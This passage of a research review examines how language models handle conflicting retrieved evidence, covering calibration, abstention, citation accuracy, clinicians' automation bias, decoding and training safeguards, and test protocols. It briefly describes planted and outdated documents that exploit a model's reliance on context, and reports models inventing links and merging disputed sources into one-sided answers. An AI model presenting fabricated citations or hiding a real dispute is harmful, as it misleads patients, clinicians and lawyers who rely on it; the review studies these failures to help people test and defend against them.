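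*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) applied these measures to HealthContradict's pairs of right and wrong health pages. It tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which were allowed to answer only yes or no. The paper calculated a model's confidence in each answer instead of asking the model how sure it was. It took the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the larger as the confidence.

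| Mean of six models | Closed-book | Right page | Wrong page | Both, right page first | Both, wrong page first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 82.4 | 91.6 | 42.5 | 82.5 | 71.4 |
| ECE | 0.151 | 0.057 | 0.456 | 0.084 | 0.168 |
| AUROC (%) | 66.5 | 81.3 | 47.7 | 75.4 | 65.4 |

Giving models a page with the correct answer improved both accuracy and calibration. When they had only a page with a wrong answer, accuracy roughly halved but confidence stayed high, so the expected calibration error (ECE) was eight times what it was with a correct page. If a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong answer was also slightly more likely to have the higher confidence. The models were instructed to answer from the page, so some of this confidence may reflect certainty about what the page claimed. But a user who saw "95% confident" would think it referred to the health question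 itself.

Contradiction itself hardly affected confidence. When Han and colleagues added a wrong page to a right one, mean confidence fell by 4.8 points if the wrong page came second and 6.0 if it came first. When they added a right page to a wrong one, mean confidence changed by less than a point in either order. Users would find such a small drop hard to notice even if the interface displayed confidence, and they wouldn't know what the confidence had been without the second page.

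The order of the two pages mattered more. Swapping them changed 18.6% of answers on average, ranging from 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B to 25.2% for Phi-4. All six models did better with the correct page first, although the advantage for Qwen3.5-9B was only 2.1 points and could be due to chance. The advantage for Meditron3-8B was 7 points, whereas the original HealthContradict study found almost no effect of order in the same model. The size of the effect therefore probably depends on the details of the set-up.

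In this experiment, Qwen3-8B answered the cholesterol question "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when it came second. Its confidence rounded to 100% both times.

Most users never see these probabilities. They see only the model's wording or its rating of its own confidence, which are not necessarily more reliable. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports that models gave wrong legal verdicts with near-maximum confidence. It proposes tracking a "high-confidence error rate", which counts wrong verdicts for which a model rates its confidence at 9 or more out of 10.

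### Refusal

Users can easily notice when a model refuses to answer, but some models refuse much more readily than others, as the German law study found with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ChatGPT-5.1. A designer who wants consistent behaviour needs a rule for when the model should abstain.

An obvious rule is to answer only when confidence is high. When Han and colleagues gave models only a wrong page, this rule lowered accuracy by one or two points compared with answering everything. They therefore combined confidence with an estimate of risk, in what they call a conflict-aware abstention score:

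score = (1 − α)c − αr

Here c is the model's confidence and r is the estimated probability that the answer is confidently wrong (wrong with confidence above 0.7). The weight α was 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with c = 0.98 and r = 0.80 scores 0.09, and one with c = 0.80 and r = 0.10 scores 0.35, so the system would give the answer with lower confidence first.

A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, computes the estimate r from the model's confidence, two related measures of certainty, and embeddings of the question and the pages. Han and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the examples, chose cut-offs that would let the system answer about 75%, 50% or 25% of questions, and applied them to the remaining examples.

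| Accuracy on answered questions (%) | Wrong page, confidence alone | Wrong page, combined score | Both pages, wrong first, confidence alone | Both pages, wrong first, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering about 75% | 40.1 | 47.2 | 75.9 | 79.6 |
| Answering about 50% | 40.4 | 60.8 | 77.6 | 88.0 |
| Answering about 25% | 39.2 | 72.6 | 79.7 | 94.1 |

The combined score was better at every level, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Qwen3-4B gave so many answers at its highest confidence that no cut-off could separate them, and under the confidence rule it answered 78% of the wrong-page questions at all three levels. This raised the confidence rule's average in the bottom row for wrong pages to 38.5% of questions answered, compared with 22.1% for the combined score. Such ties are also a real defect of confidence, since a rule can't rank answers with the same score.

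The training is a bigger concern. Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each condition, using examples from that condition with known answers, but in deployment, pages don't come marked as right or wrong. When they trained instead on a substitute label, a drop in confidence of more than 30 points compared with the right page alone, r was worse than a coin toss at picking out errors on wrong pages. The 920 pairs also cover only 81 questions, so the same question could appear in both the training and test examples, and Han and colleagues don't describe any step to prevent this. The classifier may partly have learned which questions a model gets wrong instead of how to detect conflict.

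Even in this favourable test, when the system had only a wrong page, it declined over three-quarters of the questions, and more than a quarter of the answers it did give were wrong. Users also can't tell why the system refused. "I don't have enough information" could mean that the search found nothing or that it found two good sources with opposite answers, and the user would want to respond differently to each.

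### Mentioning the disagreement

When sources disagree, a model can report both sides. Cattan and colleagues sorted conflicts by cause and graded whether answers handled each kind suitably. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, included the correct answer for 90.8% of the questions that had one. But when opinions or research findings conflicted, only 36.2% of its answers described the dispute properly. The rest usually gave only one view or heavily favoured one.

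This failure is mostly not due to a lack of ability. The share rose to 73.3% when Cattan and colleagues had the model identify the type of conflict before answering, and to 87.9% when they told it the type. The best model they tested identified the type correctly only 65.3% of the time. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 89 of 100.

Newer models still tend to merge their sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses the term "source blending" for when a search agent combines contradictory sources into one conclusion without qualification. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, give an example from September 2025. When asked whether everyone should get vaccinated, Perplexity found reliable pages with differing views but answered that vaccination was strongly recommended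 for everyone, leaving out exceptions such as severe allergies.

Liu and colleagues measure this by splitting an answer into separate claims and comparing each claim with every source. A claim is contested if at least one source supports it and another contradicts it. They count partial support as support. "Everyone should get vaccinated" is contested, while "Most people should get vaccinated, but some with severe allergies should not" isn't, because sources on both sides support at least part of it.

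Liu and colleagues had three models write 100 reports each on controversial subjects from sources that disagreed. By default, 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims were contested, 53% of GPT-5.4 Nano's and 54% of Qwen3-32B's. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute information and note conflicts barely changed these shares, which were then 50%, 51% and 56%. In GPT-5.4 Mini's default reports, only about 28% of the relevant sources opposed a contested claim on average, by the study's second measure, so the model usually sided with the majority.

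These percentages probably overstate how often the reports hid a dispute. If a report attributes one view to one source and the opposite view to another, the method may extract two contested claims, even though the reader can see the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the most detailed instructions didn't help more. The measure also gives a conspiracy site the same weight as a medical authority.

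### Citations

Citations let users check an answer, provided that the cited pages support it. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 800 common medical questions and seven models. Software compared statements with the sources cited for them across 58,000 statement-source pairs. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the software agreed with a consensus of three physicians 88% of the time.

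Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the response. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement. If a typical response had five statements, each with an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only about 17% of responses would be fully supported. The actual share was around half, so unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain responses. A response with many unsupported statements can have as many links as a fully supported one.

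More recent measurements vary with what the researchers counted. In a dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to rate the sources cited by CORA, a retrieval system the researchers had built. The physicians judged that 60.6% of the sources supported CORA's answer, and that 80.2% of questions had at least one supporting source. Outside medicine, *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) counted only statements that contradicted their own references, and found rates of 2.9% to 6.9% in reports by research agents. A statement can lack support from its reference without contradicting it, so these lower figures don't show that citations have improved.

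Models also still invent links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that eight search-augmented models made up 4.8% of their links, while two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, made up 10.7%. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%.

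Even an accurate citation can hide a conflict, because it shows the reader only the source that the model followed. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, one agent contradicted its own references less often than any other agent but contradicted expert-reviewed Wikipedia articles most often, in 24.7% of cases. It may have been accurately repeating poor sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three things a reader needs to know: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A list of links usually helps the reader check only that the source exists.

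In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA correctly answered 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the others. This works out to 24 wrong answers among the 192 questions that three physicians rated, and 11 of those answers had a source that appeared to support them. A doctor who read every citation and rejected the unsupported answers would therefore still accept nearly half of CORA's mistakes.

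### Do doctors catch wrong advice?

Experts may be more likely to notice bad advice because they can use their own knowledge as well as these cues. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

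Graders scored the quality of each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

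Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been about 28 points, if the errors didn't affect the rest. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that these physicians would have done better alone. Everyone had training, so the trial can't show whether training helps, but 20 hours of it didn't prevent the harm.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

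Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated the sources, and gave a final answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported CORA's answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

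The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomise which answers had supporting citations. Physicians who found a wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive, or those questions may have been harder. Still, the effect is large and is what one would expect when a cited document is wrong or gives only one side.

Physicians in this study committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, so people could defer more in everyday use. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

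### Explanations and warnings

Explanations have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working alone. A bare diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

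The list of alternatives most resembles an admission of uncertainty, but it did the least to prevent errors. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. When they were shown step-by-step reasoning instead, they followed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases.

But step-by-step reasoning may have helped largely because the advice that came with it was better. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and in 65% when it listed several diagnoses and only the first counted. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage from the reasoning in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis also followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning, in 25% to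 31% of cases.

A warning about the specific case worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

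The trial can't show how much of this improvement came from the traffic light, because the same physicians also saw the benchmark accuracy. The light would presumably stay green if all three models had learned the same outdated guideline. The trial conditions also favored the light. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a red light was usually worth heeding.

### Lawyers

Researchers don't appear to have run a comparable trial in which they gave lawyers planted errors, but court records show that lawyers miss even errors that are easy to check. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) counts more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations. In one, described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs repeatedly cited cases that don't exist. The total doesn't measure how often lawyers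 catch such errors, because it leaves out citations removed before filing. But a lawyer who doesn't look up a case won't discover that a later court has overruled it.

Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough. In John and colleagues' survey of law students in India, 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court, but 71.1% had received no formal training in using AI ethically. LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* describes a University of Wollongong study that observed "verification drift", in which people start out cautious and gradually come to trust the polished text. Checking is tedious and can take more time than the AI saved. Courts have ordered lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully, but Williams finds that under New York's rules, judges are left to improvise their own tests and legal aid programmes are told to track their own error rates.

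### Too many warnings

If almost every answer came with a caveat, the caveats wouldn't help users decide what to check. Cattan and colleagues' results show how easily a system can start adding too many. Having Gemini identify the type of conflict first raised its share of suitable answers by 37.1 points on disputed questions, but lowered it by 3.7 points on questions whose sources agreed, where needless hedging was a common fault.

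When conflicts are rare, a small rate of false warnings can outweigh a large gain on disputed questions. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, of which 50 are disputed. At the rates in the experiment, the extra step would improve about 19 answers and spoil about 35. It would improve more than it spoiled only if at least 9% of the questions were disputed. However, the 3.7-point drop on undisputed questions amounts to about six questions in the experiment and could be chance, and hiding a medical dispute is usually worse than adding an unnecessary caveat.

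A false warning can also lead an expert to reject good advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the lack of a supporting source was in effect a warning. When physicians started with a wrong answer and CORA had the right one, they switched to CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases if they saw a supporting source, but in only 17 of 50 if they didn't.

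## Which safeguards help, and where do they fail?

A warning leaves the reader to work out which source is right. Developers can also try to prevent wrong answers by changing which documents the system can retrieve, how the model is trained, how it chooses each word, or the steps between search and answer. Most of these changes make the model rely more on either its documents or its memory, so they correct some answers and make others wrong.

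### Curating the collection

An organisation can keep bad documents out of its collection by approving sources, recording the dates each document applies, and removing documents that a newer version has replaced. These steps also offer some protection against people who plant documents to exploit a model's tendency to rely on its context.

Outdated documents measurably harm models' answers. For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 reversals of official positions in medicine, law, software and platform policy. An outdated document flipped 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With a prompt to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so replacing an old document with its successor should usually work. Having no relevant document is also safer than having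 an old one, according to *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information.

In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) tested a check that runs when someone uploads a document. Software cuts the new file into short chunks and finds similar chunks from other files. GPT-4o mini then checks whether each new chunk contradicts any of the similar ones. If it does, the system holds the new chunk back until a person chooses to keep the old text, the new text or both, or writes a replacement.

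For the test, Zahweh and colleagues made 100 documents and a "revised" version of each, in which two of the five passages gave a wrong name or other false detail. They then asked 500 questions, 200 of them about an altered passage. The check reduced the share of those 200 questions for which altered text reached the model from 85% to 18%. Answers containing the false detail fell from 3.5% to 0.5%, but accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 63.5%, which could be chance. Accuracy had little room to improve, because the model often rejected the implausible substitutes even without the check, and accuracy was only 66.5% with no altered documents.

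This test simulated a reviewer who always kept the correct text. If a real reviewer kept last year's guideline by mistake, the system would not have the new one. The judge also found only 67.4% of the contradictions in a set of real Wikipedia passages, compared with 78.7% in the artificial documents. It is prompted to look for claims about the same period, so it might decide that guidelines from 2010 and 2020 don't conflict and admit both.

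Removing documents can cause problems too. A lawyer may need the old version of a statute, so the date-filtered legal systems keep every version and select among them. If nothing replaces a deleted document, the model may answer from memory, which can contain the same outdated advice. A strict list of approved sources can also exclude the only correct report in the first hours after an event.

### Changing how the model chooses words

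Context-aware decoding makes a model rely more on its documents without retraining it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each word, once with the document and once without, and favour the words that the document made more likely:

softmax[(1 + α) logit(y | document, question) − α logit(y | question)]

Here y is a candidate for the next word, and its logit is the raw score the model gives it. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at α = 0 the model behaves normally. Put in terms of probabilities, each candidate gets the weight

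p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Shi and colleagues give the example of an early LLaMA model that answered "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, although the document in its context listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Suppose "Two" and "Three" are the only possible answers and α is 1. The probabilities below are invented.

| | "Two" | "Three" |
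|---|---|---|
| Probability without the document | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the document | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Weight | 0.60² / 0.90 = 0.40 | 0.40² / 0.10 = 1.60 |
| Probability after the adjustment | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The document changed the answer only with the adjustment. The formula does not depend on whether the document is true. A false page that listed an extra win and shifted the probabilities by the same amount would also have raised the probability of "Four" from 40% to 80%.

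Context-aware decoding works as intended on NQ-Swap, the collection that Longpre and colleagues made by swapping names in passages. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with normal decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. The gains are smaller in newer models. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised their average score by 7.8 points on passages with false answers and lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary, true passages. A model scores well on the false passages by repeating their answers, so the 7.8-point gain means the models gave more false answers.

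Context-aware decoding is meant to make models follow documents, but it does worse when the documents are true. One passage contained the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice", and the question asked who played the character. A Llama model normally answered "Rashida Jones", but with context-aware decoding it answered "Zooey Rice". The formula favors words that are unlikely without the passage, and the model could already produce the actress's name without it. Across the six models, the method made 7.1% of the previously correct answers on ordinary passages wrong.

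Lee and colleagues reduce this damage with two separate comparisons. One replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one. The method raised scores by 7.2 points on false passages and 0.8 on true ones, but took about three times as long as normal decoding. It still makes models more likely to repeat a false document, and Lee and colleagues advise anyone who doesn't control their sources to check the passages first.

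*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) adds a gate that chooses between the model's memory and the document for each word. If the document hardly changes the probabilities and the model is confident without it, the gate uses the word from memory. Otherwise it follows the document, with a form of context-aware decoding for the few words on which the model remains unsure. In one example, a passage mentioned a 1978 announcement about relations between the United States and China. The gate kept the correct answer, 1 January 1979, while the other methods changed it to "1978".

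The gate protects against uninformative documents much better than against persuasive wrong ones. On 100 questions with plausible but misleading passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 50% correctly from memory, 29% with the passage and 31% with the gate. A persuasive passage changes the model's word probabilities a lot, and a large change makes the gate favor the document. All these decoding methods also need access to those probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

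### Training a model to choose

A model can learn to resist wrong documents if its training includes some. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the model always sees a document, it rarely tries the answer it remembers, so it can't learn when that answer would have been better. The paper's method, Knowledgeable-R1, therefore has the model answer each question both with and without the document. When the model answers correctly without the document, the method rewards it for giving that answer with the document present. It also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, so that the model doesn't stop using memory altogether.

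The table compares Qwen2.5-7B after this training with the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning with documents. The questions come from ConFiQA, whose wrong documents are artificial. Some questions involve only one false fact, and others involve several.

| Correct answers (%) | Both right | Only memory right | Only document right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several false facts, ordinary training | 93.2 | 46.5 | 72.2 | 10.4 |
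| Several false facts, Knowledgeable-R1 | 95.2 | 79.6 | 69.1 | 22.6 |
| One false fact, ordinary training | 97.3 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 8.6 |
| One false fact, Knowledgeable-R1 | 97.8 | 66.0 | 73.1 | 11.9 |

On the questions with several false facts, the model became much better at keeping a correct memory and slightly worse at accepting a correct document. Leaving aside cases where neither source is right, that trade is worthwhile unless the document alone is right more than about ten times as often as memory alone.

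How much Knowledgeable-R1 helps depends on how often the document is right. At the rates in the first two rows, it would reduce errors from about 35 to 32 in the first hypothetical set of 100 conflicts described earlier, where the document is usually right, and from about 48 to 26 in the second, where memory is usually right. A hospital with a well-maintained document collection would therefore gain much less than a service that searches the open web.

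Training can also build in the opposite preference. In *UniKnow*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow a document that contradicts memory, to use memory when the document is irrelevant, and to answer "unknown" when neither has the answer. This gave the best overall results of the seven methods they compared. With Llama-3-8B, 87.6% of responses on one set of trivia questions were correct or abstentions, compared with 70.4% when they left contradictory documents out of training. But the trained models sometimes abstained when the document was irrelevant, even though they knew the answer. Kim and colleagues also assumed that every document is true, so they taught the models to abandon a correct memory whenever a document contradicts it. They didn't measure the harm this does when the document is false.

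### Following a question through a conflict pipeline

A conflict pipeline adds steps between search and answer, so that the model doesn't have to notice a conflict and settle it all at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, give the example of a search about vitamin D that returns a 2010 guideline recommending 400 international units and a 2020 guideline recommending 600 to 800. Their system handles the question in four steps:

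1. A small classifier compares every pair of retrieved documents and looks for contradictions. It passes the pairs it is unsure about to a language model.
2. The system classifies each conflict as factual, temporal or a difference of opinion. The vitamin D conflict is temporal.
3. It resolves the conflict according to its type. For a temporal conflict, it puts the newest document first. For a factual one, it scores the documents on qualities such as authority and recency. For a difference of opinion, it keeps every view.
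4. GPT-4o mini writes the answer, here 600 to 800 units, and notes that the recommendation has changed.

An error at one step can cause an error at the next. If the system classified the two guidelines as a difference of opinion, it would present the 2010 dose as a current alternative. It identified the type of conflict correctly for 74.3% of document pairs.

The strongest rival was a single prompt that asked the same model to find, classify and resolve conflicts in one go.

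| Correct answers (%) | Plain retrieval | Single prompt | ConflictRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA | 49.2 | 63.1 | 68.9 |
| NQ-Conflict | 53.4 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| AmbigQA | 46.8 | 60.5 | 65.8 |

Most of the improvement over plain retrieval came from simply prompting the model to consider conflicts. The full ConflictRAG pipeline added another 5 to 6 points. GPT-4o graded the answers, and it may have scored ConflictRAG's higher because of their neat annotations. Wang and colleagues put the pipeline's advantage at 3.1 to 3.7 points with the annotations removed.

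They also describe ConflictQA as naturally occurring, but Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write its contradicting passages. GPT-4o inserted the conflicts in NQ-Conflict. Only AmbigQA uses natural disagreements, and its questions are ambiguous, so its documents may give different answers that are all correct.

ConflictRAG is weak when the documents agree on something false. It compares the model's closed-book answer with the answer from the documents, but if they differ, it always uses the one from the documents. If all five pages repeated the same wrong dose, the system would give that dose even if the model's closed-book answer was correct.

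*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Transparent Conflict Resolution, that gives the model's memory more weight. It calculates three numbers: how closely the document matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and how well the model seems able to answer unaided. A small trained component feeds these numbers to the model with the question. The model replaced its own answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the third number was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. In the vitamin D case, a model with high confidence in its stored answer of 400 units would therefore probably keep that outdated dose.

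This system has at least been tested on real search results. Given the top Google page for each question, Llama-3-8B answered 54.8% correctly with the system and 51.2% with the best rival method. With a larger Llama model, the lead was only 0.2 points. Ye and colleagues also claim that misleading documents overrode correct memories 29.3 points less often. That claim is unreliable because their own table labels the measure "lower is better" but shows it rising from 19.5 to 61.9 in one test.

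When a question arrives, Zahweh and colleagues' system compares the top five chunks and, if any disagree, attaches a warning to the answer rather than resolving the conflict automatically. It raised a warning for 108 of 134 questions where both versions of a fact had reached the model, and for 11 of 76 where no chunks conflicted. It might give no warning for vitamin D, because the check also requires the two claims to concern the same period.

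Another approach has the model examine the conflict in small pieces. In *Micro-Act* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model writes down what it remembers, compares it with the document, and splits the comparison into smaller ones if the text is too complex. On ConflictBank, a set of artificial conflicts, this method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 5.4% to 22.3%. The model still got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, sometimes because it invented reasons why both sides could be true. On questions without a conflict, the method lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by less than 2%.

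### Comparing the safeguards

The table shows how each safeguard is likely to affect the answer for each combination of right and wrong sources. The rows for decoding, Knowledgeable-R1 and Micro-Act are based mainly on measurements, and the other rows mostly on how the safeguards work.

| | Both right | Only memory right | Only document right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated collection | Little change | Helps if it removes the document | Harms if it removes the document | Helps if a correct document replaces the wrong one |
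| Context-aware decoding | Breaks some correct answers | Harms | Helps | Reinforces the document's error |
| Gated decoding | Protects most correct answers | Helps little if the document is persuasive | Keeps most of the benefit | No help |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | Slight gain | Gain, sometimes large | Slight gain or loss | Some gain |
| UniKnow training | Little change | Harms | Helps | Abstains if the document is irrelevant, but follows it if it is false |
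| ConflictRAG | Little change | Harms, unless another document is right | Helps | Helps only if another document is right |
| Transparent Conflict Resolution | Little change | Helps if the model is confident | Harms if the model is confident | No help |
| Micro-Act | Slight loss | Helps | Untested | Untested |

The percentages behind these rows aren't comparable, partly because the tests count opposite behaviours as correct. A model that repeated every false document would get a perfect score on NQ-Swap and close to zero on ConflictBank. A developer who chose a method by its reported gain could therefore make a system worse at handling the conflicts it faces.

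Safeguards can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Context-aware decoding is much less risky with a collection that experts have checked than with the open web, where false pages are common. Web search benefits more from training like Knowledgeable-R1's, or from a prompt that warns the model about false evidence. Such a prompt partly protected models in the medical tests. When neither the model's memory nor the retrieved text is right, the system has to search again or abstain, but abstention scores are still unreliable if the only page retrieved is wrong.

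## What should be tested before a system is relied on?

A hospital can choose its documents and safeguards carefully and still not know how often its system will be wrong. Published error rates come from other people's questions and documents, and often from older models. The hospital can measure its own rates by repeating the same questions and changing only the evidence it gives the system. Law firms and newsrooms can run the same test with their own material.

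### Seven runs of each question

| Run | What the system receives | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question, with search turned off | The correct answer, or a warning that it may be out of date |
| Correct evidence | A document with the right answer | The correct answer |
| Wrong evidence | A plausible document with a wrong answer | The correct answer and a note that the document differs, or abstention |
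| Both, correct first | The correct document, then the wrong one | The correct answer and a mention of the disagreement |
| Both, wrong first | The same documents in the opposite order | The same answer as in the other order |
| Superseded evidence | A document that used to be right | The current answer, or a warning about the document's age |
| None available | The question, with search on but nothing relevant to find | Abstention, or an answer clearly marked as coming from memory |

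Zhang and colleagues used the first five of these runs in HealthContradict. Superseded documents need a separate run because they usually look as official as current ones. The closed-book run shows what the model answers from its training alone, and the "none available" run tests whether the whole product detects that its search has failed.

A law firm has to choose the superseded text by the date of the facts. That is the older rule for the German tenant's email, but today's rule for the 2017 blood sample. A newsroom could use an early report of an accident whose death toll officials later revised.

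The test should cover the product that staff will use, including its search, filters and standing instructions. Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots this way because users depend on the search and ranking software as well as the model. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA also proposed evaluating the finished device instead of the underlying model. Innolitics summarises the paper in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The consultancy helps companies get such devices approved, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

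Testers can add the wrong and superseded documents to a separate copy of the collection, but never to the live one. If the search doesn't return a planted document, that is a good result for the search, but it doesn't show how the model handles the conflict. The testers should record the result and then insert the document directly into the model's context.

The wrong documents used in testing should be believable. Altered thresholds and invented exceptions were among the most harmful falsehoods in MedMisBench, so they make better tests than absurd claims. Real documents that turned out to be wrong make even better tests.

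Customers of a closed product often can't control what it retrieves, but they can ask about topics on which published sources are known to disagree or have recently changed, and they can paste a wrong document into the conversation. These tests are less informative than a controlled run, so a large buyer could ask the vendor for a test version that accepts planted documents and shows what the model received.

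### Questions and answer keys

Test questions should come from real work, such as past queries to a hospital pharmacy or a firm's library. They should cover facts that don't change, facts that changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and matters experts disagree on. Staff should ask them in ordinary language and without answer options, because options make the questions easier.

Testers should record the date for which each question's answer is correct, along with the source and version behind it. Otherwise, they can't tell a wrong answer from an outdated answer key, as happened with the lung-cancer questions in MedGUIDE. Some questions should state the date, but others should leave it out because users rarely give it.

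Someone who did not write the test questions should check each one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions that are easy for people but that some models get wrong. Most of their human testers could solve 251 groups of questions, but the team still threw out 115 of those groups after an audit, for reasons that included ambiguous wording and mistakes in the answer key.

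### What to count

Accuracy in each run comes first, but it doesn't show how the evidence changed individual answers. For that, the testers compare each answer with the closed-book one:

flip rate = (right closed-book, wrong with the wrong document) / (right closed-book)

correction rate = (wrong closed-book, right with the correct document) / (wrong closed-book)

Flip rate and correction rate should be measured together, because a system that ignores its documents scores 0% on both, and one that repeats every document scores 100% on both. In HealthContradict, Meditron3-8B was better than Llama-3.1-8B on both measures. When one system corrects more answers but also flips more, the choice depends on how often the documents are right.

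When the evidence contains a disagreement, the disclosure rate is the share of answers that tell the user about it. Testers should also count how often the system reports a disagreement in the correct-evidence run, where there is none. Otherwise a system could get a perfect disclosure rate by adding the same caveat to every answer.

Testers should count abstentions separately in each run, because a refusal is sensible when no evidence is available but unhelpful when the correct document is in the context. Abstentions also affect the error rate. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 3 wrong, its error rate is 3% of all questions but 5% of those it answered. Both figures are useful, and so is the number of unanswered questions, because somebody still has to answer those 40.

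### From separate runs to one error rate

The error rate in each run matters in proportion to how often users meet that condition. If f is the share of questions that fall under a condition and e is the error rate there, the overall error rate is

E = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + fₙeₙ

The shares must add up to 1, so every question belongs to exactly one condition.

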